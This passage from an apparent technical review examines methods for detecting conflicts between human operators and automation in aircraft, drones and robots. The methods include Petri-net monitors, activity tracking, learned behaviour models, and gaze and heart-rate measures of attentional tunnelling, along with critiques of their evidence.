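The software then ranks the combined states. A configuration that matches the observed mode ranks above one that does not. One combined state ranks above another if it is at least as good on both temperature and mode and better on one of them. Heating with the thermostat on came first, and cooling with it off came last. Each of the two mixed combinations was better than the other on one measure and worse on the other measure, so the software did not rank either above the other.

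Finally, the software checks each combined state against a list of reachable states. It draws up this list before the mission by following every sequence of transitions that the net allows from its starting state. The thermostat has six combinations, of which three are reachable:

| Temperature | Thermostat on | Thermostat off |
|---|---|---|
| Heating | Reachable | Inconsistent |
| Cooling, will heat again below 20 °C | Reachable | Inconsistent |
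| Cooling after a switch-off | Inconsistent | Reachable |

At time 1 the top-ranked state was reachable, so the software had found nothing wrong.

### Two broken thermostats

Lesire and Tessier then simulated a thermostat that stopped heating too early, at 24 °C. In the model, heating stops only if the temperature passes 25 °C or somebody switches the thermostat off. At 24 °C, only the second is possible. From time 4 onwards, the temperature fitted the switched-off particles, but the observed mode was still "on". This inconsistent combination stayed at the top of the ranking. It also usefully describes the fault, since the room was behaving as if the thermostat were off.

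A thermostat that stopped heating too late, at 26 °C, was harder to diagnose. Particles in the model start to cool once they pass 25 °C, so almost none could match the room's temperature as it rose further. The top-ranked state was cooling with the thermostat on at time 7 (weight 0.9985), then heating with the thermostat on at time 8 (weight 0.9970). From time 23 the best match was a switched-off thermostat, although the observed mode was still "on".

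Lesire and Tessier say that the change from a consistent to an inconsistent state between times 7 and 8 reveals the fault. But both states are on the reachable list, so the check as they define it would have passed both. An abrupt return to heating in a room that was already too warm is suspicious, but detecting it requires a rule about sequences of states. The first clear contradiction with the observed mode came at time 23.

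The weights are also misleading here because they always add up to 1, so they measure only how well each particle fits relative to the others. If all the particles are far from the measurement, the least bad ones still receive nearly all the weight, and a value of 0.9970 looks like near certainty. A vehicle monitor using this method should also record how well the best particles fit in absolute terms, because a poor fit may be the first sign of something the model doesn't cover.

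### A button that the operator has not yet pressed

Lesire and Tessier also applied the method to an unmanned aircraft flying an approach from waypoint A to waypoint B. The aircraft first descends, then begins a turn seven nautical miles from A and slows down when it reaches a heading of 144 degrees. The approach ends four nautical miles from B, where the landing procedure begins. The operator must press the approach button during the descent or the turn. The aircraft automatically sets its flaps and lowers its landing gear while it slows down.

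At time 220, the top-ranked state was an aircraft still turning, with the button not pressed. The procedure allows this because the operator still had time. However, some particles had already reached the heading at which the aircraft slows down. These particles, combined with the unpressed button, formed an inconsistent state that ranked close to the top. Lesire and Tessier propose that the monitor track such a state because it indicates a possible conflict if the operator does not press the button soon. By time 230, the operator's action had appeared in the observations, most particles were in the slowing-down place, and the system was back in a safe state.

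This counts as forecasting because, according to the best estimate, no conflict existed at time 220. One would have arisen if the aircraft had finished its turn and the operator had done nothing. But the forecast is limited, because the second-ranked state was another guess about where the aircraft might already be, not a prediction of where it would be later. That state appeared early because the position was uncertain. With a perfect position sensor, no particle would have entered the slowing-down place before the aircraft did, and the warning would have come only when the conflict began. A monitor could get a more dependable lead time (the time between a warning and the moment when harm becomes unavoidable) by running the prediction step several steps ahead without waiting for new measurements.

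Somebody would also have to decide how high an inconsistent state must rank before it triggers an alarm. Lesire and Tessier criticise an earlier measure of conflict because it varies continuously and so leads to a threshold effect. Their reachability check avoids this problem for the top-ranked state, which is either on the list or not. But the lower-ranked states, which give an early warning, still need a threshold.

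The approach and the thermostat runs were simulated. The approach is a single example in which the operator acted in time, so it gives no rate of false alarms or missed conflicts. In 2006 Lesire and Tessier were still preparing experiments in the flight simulator at Supaero, the engineering school in Toulouse.

### When the operator does nothing

A missing action is hard to interpret because an operator who has forgotten to press a button looks the same as one who is about to press it. The cockpit assistant that Dehais and colleagues proposed in 2005 deals with this by adding a timer to the particle Petri net.

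Their example is an airliner climbing to 21,000 feet. A jet stream pushes it over its speed limit, and the autopilot disconnects. The crew should deploy the speed brakes, wait for the speed to return to normal, and re-engage the autopilot. But they may not notice that the autopilot has disconnected, or they may re-engage it after the aircraft has passed 21,000 feet. In the second case, the autopilot selects its vertical speed mode and the aircraft keeps climbing away from the altitude the crew wanted.

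A second, ordinary Petri net represents the autopilot. When the autopilot disconnects or changes mode by itself, this net enters a state of potential conflict and starts the timer, while the particle Petri net tracks the aircraft and the crew's actions. If the estimated state is still in the overspeed procedure when the timer runs out, the assistant declares a conflict because the crew may have forgotten the autopilot. If the crew has completed the procedure, the net returns to normal. The assistant can declare a conflict sooner if an inconsistent state appears. This happens when the crew re-engages the autopilot too late, because the aircraft's speed and altitude match a particle but no predicted configuration has the autopilot in vertical speed mode.

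The timer lets the assistant treat inaction as evidence, but its length is a compromise. If it is too short, the assistant interrupts crews who are still working through the procedure, and if it is too long, the aircraft has already gone well past its altitude. The right length is hard to choose, since some pilots in the ten-pilot experiment were slow to act after a similar disconnection but still kept the aircraft within its limits. Dehais and colleagues did not settle on a length and planned to test the assistant with pilots in a simulator.

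### The price of modelling only the normal procedure

Lesire and Tessier define a state as consistent if it is possible given the starting state and a model of the system's *nominal* behaviour, meaning the procedure as it should go. In the normal Ressac procedure, the software and the crew's display change phase together, so a list of reachable states would not include the one in the incident, with the software in Phase 2 and the display in Phase 1. A monitor with access to both could have flagged the mismatch as soon as the safety pilot flew over alpha, before the helicopter set off in a direction that nobody expected. Engineers would not have had to specify this mismatch beforehand, because any state missing from the list is suspect. The monitor would only have to allow for the short delay before the software's message reached the ground.

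But the same monitor would already have raised a false alarm when the safety pilot correctly took over, because the normal procedure includes neither rain nor a manual landing. An engineer could prevent this by adding manual flight to the net, as Pizziol and colleagues did in theirs, but then the mismatch becomes reachable and the check does not flag it. Each legitimate deviation the engineer adds to the model removes a false alarm but may also hide a real conflict.

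The search for dead transitions, by contrast, finds the Ressac conflict only if the net includes the safety pilot's takeover. An engineer could combine the two methods by building the fuller net, searching it before the flight, and programming the monitor to detect the states in which the search found a troublesome dead transition. This would reduce the false alarms, but only for deviations that someone had anticipated.

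Operators also improvise in ways that no procedure describes. Suppose the remote pilot in the approach example sees a truck on the runway and decides not to land. The aircraft finishes its turn with the button unpressed, and the software, which detects only the missing action, finds the same inconsistency as if the pilot had forgotten to press it. This is a serious weakness because operators are most likely to depart from the procedure when something has gone wrong, which is also when they have the least time for a false alarm.

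### Explaining an odd action by a missed message

The particle Petri net tracks what the operator has done, but not what the operator knows. Pizziol and colleagues proposed adding this by giving the operator's token several possible places, using a technique called pseudo-firing. After the automation changes state and sends a message, the token may be in the new state (the operator noticed) or the old one (the operator missed the message). A fuller version adds a third possible state (the operator noticed but misunderstood).

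When the operator later does something odd, the software looks for a missed message that would explain it. Pizziol and colleagues rely here on their three earlier assumptions: the operator understands the system as the manual describes it, may miss feedback, and is more likely to miss feedback than to slip.

Each alternative is graded with possibility theory, in which 0 means impossible and 1 means that nothing counts against it. Unlike probabilities, the grades do not have to add up to 1, so two incompatible explanations can both be fully possible. A combination of two conditions usually gets the smaller of their grades.

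In this example, which uses invented numbers, a drone is inspecting a power line. In Route mode it follows its planned path, and the operator's stick turns the camera. In Hold mode it hovers, and the same stick moves the drone. A gust of wind makes the drone switch from Route to Hold, and a message appears on the operator's screen. The automation's token moves to Hold. The operator's token becomes uncertain, with a grade of 1 for Hold and 0.6 for Route, because the operator may have missed the message.

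Twenty seconds later, the operator pushes the stick hard to the left, towards the power line. If the operator knows that the drone is in Hold, this is a slip, which has a grade of 0.2 in the model. If the operator believes that it is still in Route, this is a normal way to look at the next pylon and has a grade of 1. "Noticed the message, then slipped" therefore has a grade of min(1, 0.2) = 0.2, and "missed the message, then acted correctly" has a grade of min(0.6, 1) = 0.6. The second grade is higher, so the operator probably missed the message about Hold, and the monitor can select that information to show again.

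If the operator had pressed a "resume route" button instead, the monitor could have inferred that the operator had taken in the message, because an operator who believed the drone was still following its route would have had no reason to press that button.

The conclusion in this example depends heavily on the assumption that missed messages are more likely than slips. Any grades that reflect this assumption lead to the same conclusion, so the action itself does little to decide between the two explanations. The model also omits a third explanation, that the operator moved the drone on purpose, perhaps to avoid a bird on its other side. Without it, the software will attribute a deliberate move to a missed message. Pizziol and colleagues insist that the model should always allow for the possibility that the pilot received and understood everything, which guards against treating a missed message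 as certain but does not help the software recognise a good reason for an unusual action.

The diagnosis can also come too late, since in the example the odd action is the one that sends the drone towards the power line. A monitor could use the uncertain token earlier. While Route remains possible on the operator's side, the monitor could work out which actions would be normal in Route but dangerous in Hold, and repeat the message before the operator touches the stick. This would be a true forecast, but it would give the operator more messages to read.

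The ten-pilot experiment suggests two further difficulties. The pilots who missed the unwanted climb were entering routine instructions at the time, so their actions would have contained nothing for the software to explain. The method also assumes that pilots understand the autopilot as the manual describes it, but those who mistook the unexpected levelling-off for a failure no longer did. Pizziol and colleagues propose to cover such cases with the third state, and to learn the likely misunderstandings from a database of pilots' past errors.

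### What researchers have tested

Sergio Pizziol proposed the possibilistic model for real-time conflict detection in his 2013 doctoral thesis, *Conflict prediction in human-machine systems*. In 2014, he and his colleagues wrote that the model needed further development before they could test it in real time. The thesis's summary describes an experiment with pilots, but that experiment tested the pattern for finding conflicts at the design stage, and the summary gives no test results for the real-time method. The ten pilots' failures therefore support the idea that missed mode changes cause conflicts, but they do not show that software can identify during a flight which change a pilot has missed.

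Porcher, Boulanger and Sabouret (2026), in *A Logical Model for Fixation Error Detection*, address a closely related problem in medicine: detecting when a doctor has become fixed on one diagnosis. Their software uses the symptoms to work out which diagnoses are possible, and the doctor's actions to work out which ones the doctor seems to be considering. For example, a lumbar puncture suggests that the doctor is considering meningitis, and a check of the pupils suggests a stroke. They define fixation as the gap between how possible a diagnosis is and how much the doctor appears to consider it. A remote pilot who reads every fault as a problem with the radio link would be in a similar position.

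Their work also shows a weakness in the rule of taking the smaller grade. In one example, a patient has nausea, which is only weakly associated with either pneumonia or COVID, and a scan result that points clearly to pneumonia. The grades for pneumonia are 0.1 and 0.9, and those for COVID are 0.1 and 0.1. The smaller grade is 0.1 for both diseases, so the scan has no effect on the result. Similarly, a monitor that used this rule to combine many weak clues about an operator with one clear clue could miss what the clear one showed.

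Porcher and colleagues therefore use belief functions, which can assign part of the evidence to a group of explanations without dividing it among them. They give clouded consciousness a weight of 0.7 for the group "meningitis, stroke, or flu with stroke" and leave 0.3 undecided. Low oxygen has a weight of 0.5 for "flu, or flu with stroke", with the other 0.5 undecided. Flu with stroke is the only diagnosis in both groups, so combining the evidence gives it 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. This is the evidence that supports it specifically. Its plausibility remains 1 because neither symptom is evidence against it. The weights are provisional, and Porcher and colleagues plan to set them with medical professionals. For vehicles, someone would have to set them with experienced operators.

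### How the number of states grows

In the type of Petri net that Lesire and Tessier use, no place ever holds more than one token, so the list of reachable states is always finite. It can still become very long. A net with n places has at most 2ⁿ markings. The thermostat's net has five places and so at most 32 markings, only three of which are reachable. An aircraft with ten independent settings of four positions each would have 4¹⁰ combinations, or just over a million, before the model included anything about its motion. The software can compute the list before the mission and only look states up in flight, but the predictions still have to follow every action the operator might take.

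Tracking what the operator may have missed adds to this. If the operator may have noticed or missed each of ten messages, there are 1,024 possible histories, and 59,049 if the operator may also have misunderstood each one. The software could start with histories with a single missed message and consider more complicated ones only if none of these explains the operator's action.

Gamrad, Oberheid and Söffker faced the same problem in software that detects human errors automatically. They first analysed a Petri net of the operator and the technical system by generating its complete state space, then switched to several partial state spaces of limited size to reduce the computation. Using a partial list of states would change the meaning of Lesire and Tessier's check, because a missing state may be one that the software has not computed rather than one that is impossible in the model. The monitor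 would therefore have to extend the list before it could raise an alarm.

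## Inferring what the operator believes and will do next

A control station already receives every click and command, so these are the easiest evidence for a monitor to collect about what an operator is thinking. To interpret them, the monitor needs an expectation of what the operator should do next, or of what operators usually do next. Engineers can specify this expectation in a task model, or software can learn it from the logs of earlier missions. An action that does not fit may mean that the operator has misunderstood the automation or that the expectation was wrong, and the action looks the same in both cases.

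### Checking actions against a model of the task

Activity tracking compares an operator's actions with those that a task model predicts. *GT-CATS* (Callantine, Mitchell and Palmer, 1999) describes an early example, the Georgia Tech Crew Activity Tracking System, which follows pilots of Boeing 757 and 767 airliners as they navigate with the autopilot. The system models only which task each button press serves, not the psychology of intention.

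The task model is a tree with flying the aircraft at the top. The next level contains functions such as navigating vertically, followed by the autopilot modes that can perform each function, and finally single actions such as turning a knob. Every activity has its own conditions. For example, the pilot should turn the altitude knob if the altitude on the control panel differs from the one that air traffic control has assigned. Once the two match, the pilot should press the button for VNAV, the mode that flies a programmed climb or descent. The program predicts an action when the conditions for that action and every activity above it in the tree are met. As Callantine (2003) explains in *Detecting and Simulating Pilot Errors for Safety Enhancement*, the model doesn't need to keep a record of earlier steps, because each completed step changes the state of the aircraft in a way that meets the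 conditions for the next.

When the pilot acts, the program checks whether the action matches a prediction. If it doesn't, the program waits for more data and checks whether the action belongs to another valid way of doing the same job. If not, it flags an error. The program also starts a timer when an action becomes due, and flags a possible omission if the pilot has done nothing suitable when the timer runs out. As with the timer in the cockpit assistant of Dehais and colleagues, the problem is choosing the length, and Callantine notes that the right length depends on the situation.

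In *Activity Tracking for Pilot Error Detection from Flight Data*, Callantine (2002) ran the program on a recording from NASA's Boeing 757 research aircraft. The crew were flying level at 12,000 feet when air traffic control told them to climb to 16,000. The preferred method in the task model was to set the new altitude and then press VNAV.

| What the crew did | How the program classified it |
|---|---|
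| Pressed VNAV before setting the altitude | Error, after the mode failed to engage |
| Began to turn the altitude knob | Expected action, setting not yet finished |
| Pressed VNAV again, too early | Error |
| Finished setting 16,000 feet | Correct |
| Pressed the button for another climb mode, twice | Acceptable alternative, after the mode engaged |
| Pressed VNAV during the climb | Correct |

The whole sequence took about 42 seconds. A simpler program that allowed only the preferred method would also have flagged the other climb mode. But this program could not judge an unexpected button press until the aircraft responded, and a monitor cannot always wait that long. The errors were harmless, and they were errors only according to the task model, since Callantine considered strict procedures unreasonable for test flights.

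The program processed the recording at least twelve times faster than real time, so computing speed was not a problem. *Online Analysis of High Fidelity Simulation Data* (Callantine, 2000) had already described running it live on simulator data. Obtaining the inputs was harder, because the flight data did not include air traffic control's instructions and Callantine had to take them from observations made in the cockpit. A monitor for an unmanned vehicle would have the same difficulty with anything the operator hears by radio or from a colleague in the room.

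### How well activity tracking explained pilots' actions

To test the original program, Callantine and colleagues had ten airline pilots fly five scenarios each in a simulator, where they performed 2,089 actions in total. The researchers counted an explanation as correct if it linked the action to the autopilot mode the pilot used. The program predicted and correctly explained 51% of the actions, and it explained another 28% after the fact as parts of alternative methods. A further 2% were pilot errors, which the program correctly left unexplained.

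The report's summary of results gives a higher figure of 94%, which includes the errors and another 13% of actions that the program could have explained after minor changes. The researchers chose these changes after studying the same pilots' data and had not yet tested them, so 79% is the better estimate of what the program could do.

That is a good result for a program that has to follow what a pilot is doing, but the program would make a poor alarm. It failed to explain about 440 actions correctly, and only about 40 of these were errors. If it had raised an alarm for each one, about nine in ten would have been false. The actual proportion would have been somewhat lower, because the program explained some of these actions wrongly and would not have raised an alarm for them. Even if all the proposed changes had worked, the unexplained correct actions would still have outnumbered the errors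 by three to one.

The most common error shows why the approach is useful for detecting conflicts. Pilots switched on the autopilot and then pressed VNAV, as the procedure required, but the aircraft had already begun to level off at its assigned altitude. Some had not noticed the mode change, so the button press was a visible sign of a missed transition of the kind that Pizziol and colleagues represent in their Petri nets. The program could detect that the press did not suit the current mode, but the researchers had to work out why the pilot had made it.

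### Learning the usual pattern from logs

A task model takes a long time to write and contains only the methods that its authors thought of. In *Predictive models of human supervisory control behavioral patterns using hidden semi-Markov models*, Boussemart and Cummings (2011) instead learned a model from the logs of 49 people, who each spent ten minutes controlling a simulated team of unmanned aircraft and underwater vehicles. High-altitude aircraft located targets, and the operator sent a medium-altitude aircraft or an underwater vehicle to each one and searched the vehicle's camera picture for a particular object. An automated planner chose the next destination, sometimes badly, and the operator could correct its choice or steer around threats that appeared on the map.

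The researchers first converted the clicks into events, each consisting of a type of vehicle and an operation, such as "change the destination of an underwater vehicle". They then assumed that the operator is always in one of a few hidden states, such as planning or searching, which nobody can observe directly but which make some events more likely than others. A hidden semi-Markov model describes this with four sets of probabilities:

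- πᵢ is the probability that the operator starts in state i.
- aᵢⱼ is the probability of moving to state j after leaving state i.
- bⱼ(c) is the probability of event c while the operator is in state j.
- dⱼ(u) is the probability of staying in state j for u time steps, which here lasted half a second each.

The researchers' model gives each state its own bell-shaped distribution of durations. In an ordinary hidden Markov model, the operator instead has a fixed chance of leaving the state at each step, so the shortest stay is always the most likely. That is a bad description of a camera search that usually takes about 25 seconds.

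The software learns these values by starting with arbitrary ones, estimating which hidden states would best account for the logs, and adjusting the values to fit. It repeats this until the fit to operators held out of the training data starts to get worse. The result depends on the starting values, so Boussemart and Cummings ran the procedure 10,000 times for each number of states. They chose between models using the Bayesian information criterion,

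BIC = −2 log L + P log K,

where L is the likelihood of the logs under the model, P is the number of parameters and K is the number of observations. A lower score is better, and the second term penalises models that fit the data only because they have many parameters. The best semi-Markov model had five states. Three corresponded to planning for each of the three types of vehicle, and two to camera searches with the two types that carry them out. Nobody had labelled these activities for the software. The researchers named the states afterwards by looking at the events in each one.

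The same probabilities give a forecast. When the operator changes state, the probability that the next event is c is

P(c) = Σᵢ P(i) Σⱼ aᵢⱼ bⱼ(c),

where P(i) is the probability that the operator was in state i. Suppose an operator has just finished a camera search with a medium-altitude aircraft. In the learned model, the probability of moving on to planning for that type of aircraft is 0.79, and a planning event is a change of destination with probability 0.41. A new destination for a medium-altitude aircraft is therefore the next event with a probability of at least 0.79 × 0.41 = 0.32. The durations add an estimate of when the operator will move on. Planning lasts about 8 seconds on average, so an operator who has been planning for a minute is behaving unusually.

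### What the prediction scores mean

Boussemart and Cummings scored the forecasts on a scale from 50 to 100, but the scores are not percentages. A forecast gets the most points if the model ranked the actual event as most likely, fewer if it ranked the event second to fifth, and none otherwise. A model that always ranked the actual event third would score about 80.

The five-state model scored 78.31 for predicting events, although a comparison later in the paper gives 79.5. An ordinary hidden Markov model with eight states scored 83.0, so including durations made the event forecasts slightly worse. For timing alone, the five-state model scored 97.31, but it received full marks whenever the operator's timing was within one standard deviation of the prediction, a range that covers about two thirds of a normal distribution. When the tolerance was 0.03 standard deviations or less, the timing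 score fell to between 55 and 60.

The researchers compared their models with one another but not with a simple rule such as always predicting the five most common events, so it is hard to tell how much the hidden states contribute. They tested prediction, not conflict detection. The logs came from an experiment designed for another purpose, and the researchers did not check whether the scores dropped when an operator had misunderstood a vehicle.

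Because one surprising click means little, Boussemart and Cummings would look for a run of low scores and let a human supervisor decide whether the operator was in trouble. Castonia, Boussemart and Cummings, in *The Design of a HSMM-Based Operator State Modeling Display*, designed a screen for a supervisor of two to four such operators. Boussemart and Cummings report that this work showed the models could help detect anomalous behaviour, but that the models' complexity may limit their use in real time.

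### From an unusual action to a probable belief

Bayes' rule can give the probability that an operator who does something surprising has missed something, provided we know how often operators miss such things and how likely the action is in each case. In the power-line example from the previous section, a gust has switched the drone from Route to Hold, so the operator's stick now moves the drone instead of the camera. Suppose operators miss this change one time in ten. An operator who has missed it will push the stick towards the line in the next half minute with probability 0.6, to look at the next pylon. The probability is 0.05 for an operator who has noticed the change.

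The operator pushes the stick. The probability that the operator missed the change is now

P(missed | push) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.06 / 0.105 ≈ 0.57.

A monitor that raises an alarm above 0.5 would raise one here. But the figure of 0.05 is an assumption about how often a well-informed operator moves the drone by hand. This operator might do so more often, for example to see around a pylon. If the true figure is 0.2, the calculation becomes

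P(missed | push) = 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 0.25.

The action is the same, but three out of four alarms in this situation would go to an operator who knew the mode. The push could not reveal the mistake, which is in the monitor's model of the operator.

The starting probability matters just as much:

| Probability of missing the change | Result if an informed operator pushes with probability 0.05 | Result if the figure is 0.2 |
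|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

This starting probability is also hard to choose. In the ten-pilot experiment, most pilots missed the unwanted climb, but all detected the autopilot's disconnection. An average probability of missing a mode change would have been badly wrong for both events.

A second push of the stick adds very little evidence, because an operator who is deliberately steering around a pylon will push several times for the same reason. A monitor that treated the second push as independent would count the same evidence twice and raise its original estimate from 0.57 to 0.94.

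### Where operator models go wrong

Some differences between operators are stylistic. In the test of GT-CATS, several pilots browsed the autopilot's modes, selecting one and then immediately another, while others used only a few. GT-CATS misinterpreted more of the browsing pilots' actions. Callantine and colleagues did not count browsing as an error and suspected that some of these pilots were just exploring the simulator. A monitor with the same alarm threshold for everyone would interrupt such pilots more often than others, whether or not they were confused.

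Operators' behavior also changes during a mission. Callantine and colleagues found that pilots chose simpler autopilot modes as they became busier. Newcomers learn shortcuts, and tired operators may start to skip checks. Boussemart and Cummings trained their model once, on a fixed set of logs, and suggest that future versions could keep learning during operations. This would help the model keep up with a newcomer who is improving, but it could also lead the model to treat a tired operator's skipped checks as normal.

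Emergencies are a more serious problem because the logs may not contain any. Boussemart and Cummings give the example of several systems failing at once, where an operator might respond perfectly and still receive low scores because the model was not trained on such a response. Their 49 logs total just over eight hours, so an event that happens on average once in a hundred hours would have about an 8% chance of appearing in them.

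Routine good practice can look like an error. Some pilots in Callantine's study kept turning the heading knob while the autopilot was following a programmed route, although the knob had no effect on the aircraft's course in that mode. They were lining up a display marker with the route to make the autopilot's navigation easier to check. The task model did not include this habit, which accounted for about 36% of the actions that the program failed to explain. An alarm based on those actions would have interrupted pilots who were supervising the automation carefully.

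These methods have no clicks to interpret when an operator does nothing, a problem that will grow as vehicles need fewer commands. Boussemart and Cummings acknowledge that their approach does not suit jobs that consist mainly of watching. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme met a similar problem in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, which uses logs to predict how well an operator and a team of vehicles will perform. Between interactions, an operator may be deciding which vehicle needs attention or simply watching them all. The researchers wrote that telling the two apart would require knowing the operator's intentions, and left this to future work.

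### Working without a full model of human decisions

Tessier and colleagues object that no model of human decision processes is available. Wang and Pinto partly support this, pointing out that states such as workload, trust and boredom are hard to define precisely or measure directly, although engineers have still found them useful in models. The objection rules out a monitor that claims to reproduce an operator's reasoning, but not one that makes a limited assumption about behaviour. Every method described so far makes at least one such assumption. For example, Pizziol and colleagues assume that pilots miss messages more often than they slip, which is a small model of the operator.

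Learned models avoid part of the objection because they find regularities in what operators do, without needing a theory of how people decide. The five-state model shows that such regularities exist. But a description of typical behaviour cannot show whether an action was right. Boussemart and Cummings acknowledge that their model can give the typical response but not the best one.

Another response is to calibrate the model to each operator. In the drone example, the monitor would need to know whether the operator, when aware of Hold mode, pushes the stick 5% or 20% of the time. Over 20 such occasions, an operator with the 5% rate would push it once on average, and one with the 20% rate would push it four times. This would usually be enough to tell them apart, although an operator with the 20% rate would still push it no more than once in about 7% of such samples. But someone has to know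 that the operator had noticed the mode on all 20 occasions, which is what the monitor is supposed to infer. An instructor could ask during training, but people may behave differently there, as the pilots who explored the simulator suggest.

A monitor can also keep track of its own uncertainty. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, did this with a robot arm that a person steers remotely to pick items out of a container. The software keeps a probability, or belief, b(g) for each of six possible goals. It starts with equal beliefs and updates them from the joystick command M and the operator's gaze Z. Leaving out a smoothing step, the rule is

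new b(g) ∝ P(M | g) × P(Z | g) × old b(g).

It then calculates the entropy of the beliefs, which measures how evenly they are spread:

H = −Σ b(g) log b(g) / log n,

where n is the number of goals. H is 1 when all the goals are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The controller uses H as the weight on following the operator's commands and 1 − H as the weight on moving towards the likely goals. If one goal has a probability of 0.9 and the other five have 0.02 each, H is about 0.27, so the arm mostly moves towards the likely goal on its own. When the software is unsure, the operator keeps more control.

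In an experiment with 20 participants, this method reduced the time needed to retrieve an object by at least 61% and the participants' control input by at least 60%, compared with two other ways of sharing control. But Genua and colleagues told the participants which items to pick, and the software was designed on the assumption that the goal was always on its list. H measures only the uncertainty among the goals on that list. If an operator wanted something else, the probabilities of the listed goals would still add up to 1 and could concentrate on a nearby item. H would then be low, and the controller would take over more of the movement while aiming for the wrong goal.

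Boussemart and Cummings' running score partly covers this gap because it measures how well the model has predicted the operator's last ten or so events. A model that suits the operator badly will score low even if its individual predictions have high confidence. But they acknowledge that a run of low scores can mean either that the operator is behaving abnormally or that the situation is outside what the model has learned, so the same score would have to signal both a problem with the operator and a reason to distrust the model.

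A designer can reduce the problem by explicitly including in the monitor's model the possibility that the operator is right. In the drone example, suppose there is a 0.1 probability that the operator missed the change to Hold, a 0.1 probability that the operator noticed it and has a good reason to move the drone, and a 0.8 probability that the operator noticed it and has no such reason. The first two kinds of operator push the stick with probability 0.6, and the third with probability 0.05. After a push, a missed change and a good reason each have a probability of 0.375. Because the two explanations are equally likely, the monitor would need different evidence to choose between them, such as a camera picture showing an obstacle on the drone's other side.

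## Detecting narrowed attention from gaze, heart and brain signals

An eye tracker can record where the operator was looking, which a log of clicks and commands does not show. If the operator's eyes never went near a message about a mode change, the operator almost certainly did not read it. Gaze is better evidence of this than the operator's next button press. Heart rate and brain activity give less direct clues, mainly about effort and surprise.

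Researchers became interested in these signals because they suspected that conflict itself narrows attention, an effect called attentional tunnelling. Tessier and Dehais describe a vicious circle in which an unexpected change of plan brings operator and automation into conflict. The operator then concentrates so hard on the immediate problem that they miss the alarms that would explain it, so the conflict continues. *Ocular metrics for detecting attentional tunnelling* (Regis, Dehais and colleagues, 2012) uses the psychologist Christopher Wickens's definition of tunnelling as keeping attention on one source of information, one explanation or one goal for longer than is optimal, given the expected harm from neglecting everything else. Tessier and Dehais also cite a report by the BEA, the French air accident investigator, which attributes more than 40% of casualties in light aircraft crashes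 to tunnelling.

### The robot that drove itself home

Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, set up such a conflict with a real ground robot. The 13 participants worked at ISAE and had all operated robots before. Each sat in a closed room with no view of the robot and controlled it from a screen, which showed a panoramic video above a map, a message panel, a battery and sensor display, and indicators for control mode and mission stage. In supervised mode, the robot drove between waypoints on its own. Moving the joystick overrode it until the operator let go.

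The mission lasted about four minutes. The robot drove to a search area and scanned for a target, a metal object with a short text on each side. The operator then received a message to take over, steer to within 1.5 metres of the target and compare the two texts. During this task, an experimenter triggered a simulated battery failure, and the robot set off for its base by the shortest route.

On the screen, the battery icon turned orange above the words "Low battery", the mode indicator switched to "Supervised" and flashed twice, and the mission display changed from "Search Target" to "Back to Base". The participants had practised a low-battery event once during their 20 minutes of training, and they knew that the right response was to let the robot return to base.

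Nine of the 13 participants kept trying to reach the target. Whenever they released the joystick, the robot rolled away, so they took over again and drove it back. They had 50 seconds to notice the failure. Afterwards, all nine said the robot's behaviour had surprised them and that they had noticed none of the three changes. The other four quickly noticed the failure and let the robot go home. Nine out of 13 is 69%, but with so few participants the 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 91%.

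The researchers divided the screen into eight areas of interest, with a ninth for everything else, and recorded gaze and heart rate throughout.

| After the battery failure | Nine who kept steering | Four who let the robot go |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the battery display | None | All |
| Share of viewing time on the video | 95.43% | 82.10% |
| Areas scanned (mean) | 3.11 | 7.75 |
| Switches between areas per minute | Fell | Rose |
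| Heart rate above resting level | 16.77 beats per minute | 3.21 beats per minute |

Dehais and colleagues conclude that the conflict caused stress and excessive focus. The figures are consistent with that, but there is a simpler explanation for much of the difference between the columns. After the failure, the nine were still steering a robot by video, while the four had stopped and could look around the screen and relax, so the table partly compares two tasks. The researchers ran no statistical tests on the group of four because it was so small.

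Comparing the nine participants with themselves across stages of the mission has a different weakness. The share of time they spent looking at the video rose from each stage to the next, including the stages before the conflict. Nobody carried out the same mission without a battery failure, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the conflict from the effect of steering close to a target for another minute.

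The two groups also differed before anything went wrong. In the first three stages, the four who later noticed the failure spent less time on the video and scanned more areas. Their heart rates were lower in the second and third stages. Dehais and colleagues suggest that such differences could help to predict whose attention will tunnel. They argue that conflict narrows attention, but the early differences would also fit another explanation, that the other operators' attention was already narrow and this made the conflict last. If so, a monitor could use narrowed gaze to predict trouble before a mode change, rather than only to confirm a conflict that has already begun.

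### From five measurements to an alert level

The first detector built from these data combined gaze and heart rate using fuzzy logic, which replaces yes-or-no conditions with degrees between 0 and 1. *Towards human operator 'state' assessment* (Pizziol, Dehais and Tessier, 2011) presents it as a way to estimate an operator's "symbolic state", and Tessier and Dehais describe its parts.

The detector takes three measurements from the eye tracker: the percentage of time spent looking at the video, the number of areas scanned within a set interval, and the number of switches between areas in that interval. Rules written by experts combine these into a level of *focus*. Heart rate and its standard deviation give a level of *cardiac stress*. A final set of rules combines focus and cardiac stress into a level of attentional tunnelling, shown as green, yellow or red.

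To illustrate such rules with invented numbers, suppose that "a high share of time on the video" rises linearly from degree 0 at 80% to degree 1 at 96%. An operator at 92% then has a degree of (92 − 80) / (96 − 80) = 0.75. Suppose also that "few areas scanned" has degree 0.9 and "few switches" has degree 0.8. If a rule for focus requires all three, a common choice is to take the smallest, so focus is 0.75. If cardiac stress is 0.6, a rule that requires both focus and stress gives a tunnelling level of 0.6, which might show as yellow. An engineer can read these rules and see why the light changed. However, someone has to choose the 80% and 96% thresholds, and even the four participants who understood the robot's behaviour spent 82% of their viewing time on the video.

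Tessier and Dehais show the detector's output for two participants, one whom the experimenters had already labelled as tunnelled and one whom they had labelled as having perceived the conflict. For both, the alert went from green to red during manual steering. It stayed red until the end of the mission for the tunnelled participant. For the other, it was still red after the battery failed, then dropped to yellow about five seconds after the conflict ended and to green about five seconds later.

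Tessier and Dehais consider both results consistent with what the participants did. But both alerts had turned red before there was any conflict. When the battery failed, the detector gave the same output for a participant who was about to notice and one who never did. The outputs differed only after one participant had let go of the robot, and by then joystick data alone would have distinguished the two. The second participant may have been tunnelled until noticing, but nobody measured that independently of the gaze and heart data.

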